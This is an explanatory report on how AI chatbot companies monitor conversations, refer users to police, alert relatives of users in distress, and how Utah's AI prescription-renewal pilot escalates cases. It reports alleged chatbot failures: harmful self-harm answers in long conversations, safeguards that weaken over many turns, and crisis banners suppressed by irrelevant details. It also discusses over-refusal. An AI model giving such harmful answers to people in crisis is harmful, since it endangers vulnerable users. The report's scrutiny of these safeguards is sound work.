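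OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it linked to news reports about two cases. Two arrests out of more than 200 referrals are weak evidence for such a general claim, and one of the two men arrested denies guilt.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first should appear in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and should include anonymised examples and "relevant data". OpenAI has not committed to any particular numbers. The most useful would be how many accounts were flagged, reviewed, investigated, banned and referred to the police. Readers could then replace the assumptions in the calculation with real figures, except for the number of planners the system missed. OpenAI would also have to ask the police what they found, because it cannot tell from its own logs whether a referral was justified.

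Referrals are separate from government requests for data, in which an authority approaches the company. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists three kinds of request for January to June 2026.

| Request | Number |
|---|---|
| Non-content data, such as account details | 620 |
| Content, such as messages | 146 |
| Emergency requests | 28 |

In these cases the authority already has a suspect or an investigation, but in a referral the company may be the first to raise any suspicion, so its judgement matters more. The same page records 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual exploitation in those six months. American law requires companies to report child abuse material when they find it. Much of that material can be matched with known images, but there is no comparable reference list for violent intent.

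### A farmer in Brazil and an analyst in Florida

One case that OpenAI linked to concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. According to Rijo, the authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The police arrested him, and he spent 54 days in custody. He was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

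His lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, nobody can properly judge what he meant. For example, the message "Yes, the second one, but he should do it on Friday" would be harmless if ChatGPT had just offered two endings for a crime story, but evidence of a plan if it had offered two ways to approach a house. The replies could also show that the chatbot had introduced the violent idea, which might matter to a court deciding how serious the user was.

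A case in Florida suggests that the Brazilian file was not an isolated case. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by USA Today, describes a 25-year-old financial analyst who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI informed the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his chats. An officer who read them noted that the file contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

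In this case the police had evidence besides the chats. They visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of threats and harassment he had sent her directly. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August and received eight years' probation, without a formal conviction. The chats alone would have been less reliable, because he had told ChatGPT he had bought several guns but his lawyer said he owned none, according to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*.

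The case also shows that a referral can be slow. According to the Korean account, he made the threats in March, so the deadline he had set himself may have passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the file. It is unclear how much of the delay was due to OpenAI and how much to the FBI.

OpenAI may have a privacy reason for leaving out the replies, since sending less text reveals less about the user. But the user didn't write the replies, and they can also embarrass the company, as the Tumbler Ridge complaints show. A better way to protect privacy would be to send both sides of the relevant exchanges, with timestamps, and hold back unrelated conversations. OpenAI could also include a digital fingerprint of the complete conversation, so that the defence could later check the full text against it.

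### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic has also referred users to the police. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, reports that a woman in Florida faces a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. The charge carries a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts this as one of two Anthropic referrals within six weeks. The other involved a user in San Francisco who allegedly threatened Anthropic's chief executive.

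Brinsa, a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, criticises Anthropic for publishing no threshold for either case. OpenAI's "imminent and credible" threshold is vague, but it gives users and courts some standard for judging a decision. Anthropic's lack of a published threshold is more awkward in the San Francisco case, because the company was assessing a threat against its own leader. It had good reason to call the police about a real threat, but a published standard would make it easier to show that it would have done the same for a stranger.

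The analyst whom OpenAI reported had a particular victim and had contacted her many times. If someone who had only described violent thoughts to a chatbot were charged, it would be harder to decide whether those private messages were threats at all. The answer in the case of the Florida woman, who has been charged but not convicted, will depend on what she wrote and did.

### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

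By the end of August 2026, lawsuits from seven families had reached the federal court in northern California. School staff and students who survived the shooting then filed 30 more (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province filed its own suit on 21 September, and by mid-November there were 41 suits.

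OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia. In motions quoted by Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, it said that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation, and that the witnesses were in the province. The plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules would leave some families with very little compensation.

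In November OpenAI also asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. The free-speech argument applies mainly to ChatGPT's replies and seems less relevant to the claim that employees read alarming messages and failed to call the police.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the chats sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing advice on making weapons. She said a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. The parties still have to negotiate over the complete logs. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI filed another motion to dismiss on 7 December. The court does not appear to have ruled on dismissal or on moving the cases to Canada.

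The plaintiffs base their argument about a duty to warn on a rule for psychotherapists. American law does not normally require people to protect a stranger from someone else's violence, but in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court made an exception for therapists whose patients threaten someone. A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and after he killed her, her parents sued because nobody had warned her. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar.

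OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the therapist's duty concerns a serious threat against an identifiable person. Both points have some merit. A therapist has met the patient, can ask questions and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while OpenAI's reviewers have only text from strangers. And if Van Rootselaar had named no target by June 2025, even a therapist might not have had a duty to warn anyone.

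But a court could accept the plaintiffs' claim without treating every conversation as therapy. It could recognize a narrower duty that starts when trained staff conclude that a user is likely to hurt someone. Human reviewers had read these chats, and two of them allegedly considered the threat credible. Such a duty would cover few cases and would not require the company to guess at other users' intentions.

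The objection to such a duty is that it could penalize companies for reviewing flagged chats. A company whose staff never read them would never form a belief that obliged it to act. A court or legislature could avoid this by also requiring large chatbot companies to monitor for serious threats, but that would make surveillance of private conversations compulsory.

Liability could also push companies to report too much, since they would face large damages for a missed attack and usually none for sending the police to an innocent person's home. The result of the Tumbler Ridge cases will therefore affect many users who have no connection with violence. OpenAI is also being sued in Florida by a woman over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not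 Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Canada's response

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting two weeks after the shooting. In the letter that followed, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. A direct contact could save time, since the Brazilian referral had to go through the FBI and a ministry. The promises were voluntary, and the letter included no dates or penalties.

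In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would create a Digital Safety Act and an accompanying commission. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who runs a Canadian AI safety organisation, called it an important first step whose value would depend on the details. The most important detail for this case is whether a protocol must include a referral, and at what level of risk.

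British Columbia's attorney general at the time, Niki Sharma, welcomed the online safety bill but thought it fell short (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). Pressure is also growing in the United States, where a coalition of state and local prosecutors urged AI companies on 3 December to expand their safeguards against the planning of gun violence (ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026)).

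### A lower threshold for referrals

The case for referring more people to the police rests on the difference in harm. An unnecessary police visit is frightening and sometimes dangerous, but a mass shooting kills people and damages a whole town. It therefore makes sense to refer someone even when the probability of an attack is fairly small.

Under an adapted version of the rule from the refund example, a referral is worthwhile if the chance that the user is planning an attack, multiplied by the chance that the police can stop it and by the harm of the attack, exceeds the harm of a mistaken visit. Suppose an attack is as bad as 20,000 mistaken visits and the police would stop one in ten of the planned attacks referred to them. The company should then refer anyone with more than a 1 in 2,000 chance of planning an attack.

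In the earlier example, about 1 in 1,100 of the people the classifier flags is planning violence. By this rule, the company should skip human review and send the police all one million names. That conclusion is absurd because the value of each referral depends on how many others the police receive. No police force could visit a million people, and once officers stopped reading the list, they would no longer prevent one attack in ten.

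Smaller changes have the same problem to a lesser degree. The company could lower the reviewers' threshold, or it could lower only the classifier's. The error rates below are again assumptions.

| Policy | Planners referred | Harmless users referred | Extra harmless referrals per extra planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original thresholds | 720 | About 1,000 | – |
| Reviewers pass on 90% of planners and 0.5% of others | 810 | About 5,000 | 44 |
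| Classifier catches 95% of planners and flags 0.5% of others | 760 | About 5,000 | 100 |

With these numbers, loosening the reviewers' standard finds more planners than making the classifier more sensitive, for the same number of mistakes. It also adds no flags to review, while the more sensitive classifier would add five million. But the looser standard would reduce the share of referrals that are correct from 42% to 14%. A detective who has investigated six harmless people in a row may take the seventh referral less seriously.

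Whether finding one more planner justifies 44 mistaken referrals depends on how the police respond. A phone call or a check of existing records does little harm. Sending armed officers to the door of a person in a mental health crisis could cause a death. The risk is greater in countries where the police mistreat suspects or where the "violence" might be a plan to resist the government, so a company that applies one threshold worldwide can't expect the same consequences everywhere.

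A lower threshold could also change what people write. Many people have violent thoughts they don't want and will never act on, and some may find it easier to mention them to a chatbot than to a doctor. If they believe that describing these thoughts frankly could bring the police, they may stop mentioning them, and the chatbot could then no longer encourage them to get help. People who are planning violence can switch to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company reads the logs.

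Relatively few departures would cancel the benefit. In the example, the company finds 810 of 1,000 planners under the looser review standard, instead of 720. If the new policy drove away one planner in nine, the company would find 720 of the remaining 889, no more than before, and would still report 4,000 more harmless users. Nobody seems to know how many people would leave, but OpenAI says Van Rootselaar wrote that she would use another model when ChatGPT's answers became safer, which suggests that some would.

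For these reasons, the Tumbler Ridge case supports changing how OpenAI handles its most worrying cases more than it supports referring many more people to the police. If two reviewers did recommend calling the police, violence was far more likely in that case than with an ordinary flagged account. A company could require a second opinion from an outside specialist whenever it overrules such a recommendation, and record the reasons. It could also keep checking for new accounts that those few people open after a ban. Both measures would take some staff time and reduce privacy somewhat, but they would affect people whom trained reviewers already considered dangerous.

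## ChatGPT and users in distress: alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI's staff read Jesse Van Rootselaar's chats and decided against calling the police. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed that August against OpenAI and Sam Altman, his parents allege that software flagged hundreds of his messages and nobody intervened. OpenAI has since added ways to alert a parent or friend when a user seems to be in danger.

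### The flags in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and within months he was telling it that he thought about suicide. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he sent and flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user between conversations, had recorded his age.

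According to the complaint, OpenAI could have ended these chats or sent them to a reviewer but did neither. On his last night, Adam uploaded a photograph that made his plan clear to anyone who had read the earlier messages, and the software gave it a self-harm score of 0%.

The complaint doesn't explain how the lawyers obtained the scores. Adam's parents found the chats on his devices, and OpenAI offers its moderation program to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run the messages through it after his death. If so, the scores show what the program could detect, but not what OpenAI's logs contained at the time. OpenAI's records should settle this.

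The family's amended complaint, filed in October 2025, also blames changes to ChatGPT's instructions (Ostrovsky, 2025). In May 2024 OpenAI allegedly replaced a rule to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to let users feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Refusing to talk can leave a suicidal person more alone, so there is a case for letting the model continue. But a model with those instructions needs a way to bring in another person when talking isn't helping, and OpenAI's process for self-harm didn't include one.

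OpenAI answered the complaint on 25 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it, and that it did not cause his death. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that he had also told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Insurance Journal (2025) that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

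Like the 1,800 refusals to Van Rootselaar, ChatGPT's 100 recommendations don't rule out dangerous answers in between. They also suggest that software could have flagged Adam for human review.

The case does not appear to have reached trial. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped it with 11 other suits and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping, and the Raines opposed it. The new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

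*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. The seller of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, while people harmed by a service usually have to prove negligence. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, with many claims like those Meta had recently settled.

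### Who learns that a user is in danger

The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the Raines wanted ChatGPT to check users' ages, offer parental controls and automatically end conversations about suicide methods. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and a trusted-contact feature for adults in May 2026.

ChatGPT's mildest response is to show a local helpline in the chat, such as 988 in the United States, and encourage the user to talk to a professional or someone close to them. In September 2025, OpenAI also announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would switch some conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, when its software detected acute distress. It chose reasoning models because they had followed its safety rules more consistently in tests. OpenAI's April and May 2026 posts about distress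 don't mention the switch, so it is unclear how it works with the current models.

A parent can receive alerts only if the parent and teenager both agree to link their accounts. If software detects signs of acute distress and trained reviewers then find them too, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification. Parents cannot read the chats and receive only the information OpenAI thinks they need to keep the teenager safe.

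*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a slightly different feature for adults. A user names a trusted contact in ChatGPT's settings, and that person must accept within a week. If software later flags a conversation, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start talking to them. Reviewers then read the conversation, and OpenAI aims to complete this review in under an hour. If the reviewers find a serious concern, the contact gets a short message.

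OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample alert to a woman's sister. The alert names the woman and says she discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. It links to advice on starting a supportive conversation, warns that the system may have misread the chat, and says the sister is not responsible for keeping the woman safe. It doesn't quote anything the woman wrote.

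| Response | Who learns of it | What they learn | Who agreed | Intended speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline in the chat | User | Where to find help | No separate consent | During the chat |
| Switch to another model | Nobody outside the chat | Nothing | No separate consent | During the chat |
| Human review for a trusted contact | Reviewers; ChatGPT warns the user | The flagged conversation | User, by adding a contact | Under one hour |
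| Alert to a parent | Parent with a linked account | Signs of distress, no chats | Parent and teenager | No published target in the April post |
| Alert to a trusted contact | One adult | Suicide came up in a worrying way, no chats | User and contact | After the review |

The warning gives the woman a chance to call her sister herself, and the alert won't take her by surprise. It could also prompt her to remove her sister from the settings, which OpenAI lets users do at any time. OpenAI doesn't explain whether removing her cancels an alert already under review. It also doesn't describe any way for the sister to report back, so reviewers may never find out whether they were right.

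All these alerts depend on someone setting them up beforehand. Charbel Habib, one of the newer plaintiffs, lost his 15-year-old son Mathias to suicide in Lebanon in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI introduced parental controls. He alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversations nor alerted emergency services. Focal News quotes him as saying that the family had not been worried about the technology. Parents who see no danger have little reason to link an account. Trusted contact alerts also can't help adults who have nobody to name, though isolated people may need them most.

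### Why OpenAI didn't call the police

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes how OpenAI handled self-harm and threats to others differently in 2025. ChatGPT offered sympathy and a helpline to users who wrote about hurting themselves. If a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, OpenAI sent the conversation to human reviewers, who could inform the police. In *Helping people when they need it most*, posted on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private.

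Another reason for the distinction is that sending police to someone in a mental health crisis can be dangerous. The possible victim of a threat also doesn't know about it and can't ask for help, whereas a suicidal user is already in the conversation and can be persuaded to seek help. But privacy is a weak reason for telling nobody when someone may die that night, and a company could tell people other than the police.

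OpenAI has since accepted part of that argument. Reviewers now read some conversations about self-harm, and OpenAI may alert the user's relatives or friends. Altman wrote in September 2025 that the company would try to reach a suicidal teenager's parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities when harm was imminent. It is hard to see how OpenAI would reach parents who have never linked an account. For adults, the old distinction between self-harm and harm to others seems to remain, because the April 2026 policy provides for police referrals only when there is a risk to others.

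### More than a million users a week

OpenAI published its first estimates of distress among users on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. The numbers of people below are based on the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that Altman had reported earlier that month.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
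| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Clinicians helped OpenAI define the signs, and software searched conversations for them. OpenAI warned that such rare events are hard to measure and that small changes in method can change the results a lot. If the software wrongly marked only one user in 2,000 as suicidal, those errors would account for 400,000 of the 1.2 million. The software would also miss people who only hinted at what they meant. The groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people twice.

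The figures don't show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal. In the US government's 2023 National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 5% of American adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in the previous year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are at risk. Reviewing all 1.2 million conversations at five minutes each would take 100,000 hours a week, or about 2,500 full-time reviewers. If one in 100 of these users had a trusted contact or a linked parent, 25 reviewers would be enough. That may be partly why OpenAI can promise a review within an hour from what it calls a small team.

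OpenAI does not seem to have published newer estimates, or the number of alerts it has sent.

### What tests of chatbots have found

Software must detect distress before an alert can go out, and a chatbot's answer matters most when no alert follows. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, led by Ryan McBain, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. Clinicians had first rated how risky a direct answer would be. McBain told Fortune (2025) that all three regularly refused the six riskiest questions. On questions one risk level below, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Refusing more often wasn't always better, because some of the lower-risk questions came from people who needed information about getting help.

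The RAND team asked single questions, but Adam exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT. OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken over a long exchange, so a model that first recommends a hotline may later give an answer that breaks its rules. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI's test results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o correctly handled 100% of requests for self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The multi-turn tests may also have contained harder requests, so length may not explain the whole drop.

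Common Sense Media, a charity that reviews technology for families, and a Stanford University laboratory found a similar pattern in November 2025. Their testers posed as teenagers with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots often responded well to an explicit mention of suicide in a short exchange, but missed warning signs spread over a longer, more natural one. This was an expert assessment that gave no failure rate, but its conversations were closer to how teenagers use chatbots than a list of test questions would be.

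Irrelevant details can also stop the helpline message from appearing. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health service with invented patients. When one patient described suicidal thoughts, the crisis banner appeared every time. When the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same description, the banner did not appear in any of 16 attempts, and a user would not know it was missing.

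Newer models probably do better. In the October 2025 post, OpenAI reported that its updated GPT-5 model gave acceptable answers in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Software graded these answers. Clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so another expert would often dispute even a careful human reviewer's decision.

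### California's SB 243

California was early to regulate this. SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, so it would not cover the shop's chatbot. The law probably covers ChatGPT, since many people use it for company, though OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general tool.

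Operators must have and publish a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must also disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. When they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user of this at least every three hours, suggest a break and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

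The law does not require operators to alert a parent, a friend or the police, or to have a person read the conversation. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. That number will be hard to interpret, because repeated referrals to one user would raise the total even if none of them helped. By OpenAI's account, ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times. A count of users who kept writing about suicide after repeated referrals would be more useful, because it would show how many people the helpline messages aren't helping.

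Some evidence supports the law's focus on companion chatbots. Brewster and colleagues (2025, *JAMA Network Open*) tested 25 chatbots with simulated adolescent health crises. Companion bots responded appropriately in only about one case in five, compared with more than four in five for general assistants.

### Unsafe parents, false alarms and missing trials

A parent may be the reason a teenager is in distress. If a girl tells ChatGPT that she wants to die because her father hits her, an alert to her father could put her in more danger, even if it quotes nothing from the chat. After an alert, a boy who hasn't told his parents that he is gay may face questions he can't safely answer. The teenager has to agree to the link, but a controlling parent can insist on it. Under-18s also can't use the trusted contact feature, which lets adults choose whom OpenAI tells, so they can't name an aunt or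 a teacher instead.

OpenAI could let teenagers name another adult as a contact, whom reviewers would alert if they suspected from the chat that a parent was dangerous. Some parents would object to a company deciding to tell another adult, such as an aunt, before telling them. OpenAI could limit how often this happened by allowing it only on a few listed grounds, such as a described assault, and reviewers could record their reason each time.

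Any system that looks for a rare danger raises many false alarms, as with violence. In Lawrence, Kansas, where software scans pupils' school accounts, officials dismissed almost two-thirds of more than 1,200 alerts over ten months, the Associated Press reported in 2025. Human review before ChatGPT sends an alert should lower that rate, but the remaining mistakes can still do harm. A student whose mother once received an alert about a poem may not tell ChatGPT or her mother when she is really in trouble.

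Some users already dislike having their chats read. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled people about how private their conversations were. The trusted contact feature avoids part of this problem because the user opts in and gets a warning first. But a teenager who links an account at 13 may forget about it by 16, so a yearly reminder of how the alerts work would be fairer.

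No published trial seems to have tested whether chatbot alerts prevent suicide attempts or deaths. The closest evidence comes from the Youth-Nominated Support Team, an American programme for adolescents in hospital after suicidal thoughts or an attempt. The adolescents named adults they trusted, and staff trained these adults and phoned them every week for three months. King and colleagues (2019), in *JAMA Psychiatry*, checked death records for the 448 participants 11 to 14 years later. Two people in the programme had died, compared with 13 in the group that received only usual care.

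The numbers are small and include deaths from all causes, and the programme had shown little lasting effect on suicidal thoughts when researchers first measured it. Even so, the result gives some reason to think that involving a chosen adult can help. But a ChatGPT contact gets far less support, only a message of a few sentences and a link to advice, which may arrive in the middle of the night.

OpenAI has enough users to run a randomized trial. It could not ethically withhold alerts in the most serious cases, but when reviewers disagree it could choose at random whether to send one, provided users had agreed to this when they signed up. Deaths would be too rare to be the main measure. If one in 1,000 such users would otherwise die within a year and alerts prevented a fifth of those deaths, the trial would need about 350,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.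 More realistic measures are whether the contact got in touch that day, whether the user found it helpful and whether the user later attempted suicide. Researchers should also check whether users stopped mentioning suicide to ChatGPT after an alert, because fewer flagged conversations could mean that people felt better or that they had learned to keep quiet.

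## Prescription renewals in Utah: sending doubtful cases to doctors

Doctors nearly always agree to renew a blood pressure tablet that a patient has taken for years. They check first because a few of these patients have developed a new illness or started another drug that makes three more months on the tablet unsafe. In January 2026 Utah began letting an AI system built by the New York company Doctronic do this check. The system renews existing prescriptions and passes requests it can't settle to doctors. OpenAI's reviewers, by contrast, look for users who may be dangerous.

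State law normally allows only licensed professionals to authorise a prescription renewal. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend such rules for a limited time so that a company can test a product under supervision, which is known as a regulatory sandbox. Its terms for the company Doctronic are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), which all the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in the title. As long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedure, the state won't penalise it for letting software authorise renewals, but injured patients can still sue. The agreement lasts 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 months.

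### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Patients first confirm that they are in Utah, name the drug and choose a pharmacy. They then upload an identity document and a selfie and pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026). Next they photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the picture and checks that the name matches. It also searches Surescripts, a national network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

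The system then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal seems appropriate, it prepares a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pharmacist can see that an AI system produced the prescription and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. The system must escalate complex cases and those where the information conflicts or the answers suggest a complication. Escalated patients get an appointment by phone or video.

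Under the agreement, if the software can't read the label or match the name, the patient gets an email address for technical support instead of an appointment. Someone who recently married and changed their name may therefore run out of tablets while waiting for a reply.

Doctronic may renew only the 192 drugs on an agreed list. The list excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances such as opioid painkillers. The system cannot start a new drug or change a dose, and patients must still see a clinician periodically.

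### Less review in each phase

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase one, the agreement requires doctors to review renewals for the first 250 patients overall, although Medical Economics (2026) reported that they would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. With nine classes on the drug list, that would have meant 2,250 reviews. The list covers 192 drugs, so 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and doctors may finish phase one without seeing a request for some of them. Unless the state has since amended it, the agreement also requires doctors to review every decision in phase two, although Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription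 refill pilot program in Utah* describes that phase as a 10% sample.

The state says the system must prove consistently safe in phase one before phase two begins. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no threshold for passing.

Each month Doctronic reports to the state how many requests its system accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed and how often the doctor agreed. It also sends complaints, its doctors' observations and excerpts from a random sample of conversations. After about three months the state had received two reports, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where doctors had disagreed with the system, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate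 at worst. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the state thought unlikely to harm ordinary users.

Doctronic must log every decision point in its system, so the company should be able to reconstruct any renewal. But the agreement exempts the system from a telehealth rule that gives patients access to their records, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that a patient's usual doctor gets no alert about a renewal.

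### The first five months

Utah published its first results in May 2026. Doctronic's system proposed renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals. For the remaining 9%, they wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. In total, 97% of the proposed renewals were approved by at least one doctor, according to Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026).

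| Outcome | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| System proposed renewal, first doctor agreed | 655 |
| System proposed renewal, only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| System proposed renewal, neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| System escalated, doctor agreed | 193 |
| System escalated, doctor thought it overly cautious | 87 |

Published accounts of the results don't include the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The cases all date from phase one, which covers 250 patients. If there were 250 requests, the system proposed about 180 renewals, and about five of those had neither doctor's approval. With so few cases, the long-run share of proposed renewals that neither doctor would approve could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%.

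The 97% figure also favors the system, because a proposal counts as correct if either doctor accepts it, and only proposals the first doctor questioned went to a second. If second doctors had checked the other 655 and questioned 3% of them, another 20 renewals per 1,000 would have been in dispute.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, but the doctors were judging information that the system had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay and the system didn't ask, the doctor would probably approve the renewal too. The doctors also work for Doctronic. The state has since arranged an independent check of the data.

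In July the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but Fierce Healthcare found the pilot still in phase one after seven months. The state has meanwhile widened its programme. In October, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported on new pilots that include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have joined, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). There seem to be no newer figures for Doctronic and no announcement of phase two.

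### When a doctor's time is worth the cost

The shop's rule for refunds also works here: a case should go to a doctor when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of the review. Suppose a wrong renewal costs $5,000 on average, counting treatment and harm, and a review costs $20. The threshold is then:

20 / 5,000 = 0.4%

The system should escalate any request with more than a 1 in 250 chance of being wrong to a doctor. Both costs behind this threshold are assumptions. Doctronic's agreement describes its escalation triggers only in general terms.

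The threshold should depend on the drug. If a mistake with a hay fever tablet costs $200, the threshold is 10%. If a mistake with a blood thinner costs $100,000, the threshold falls to 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. A new system could hardly prove it was that reliable, so it makes sense to send patients on blood thinners to a doctor at the first warning sign.

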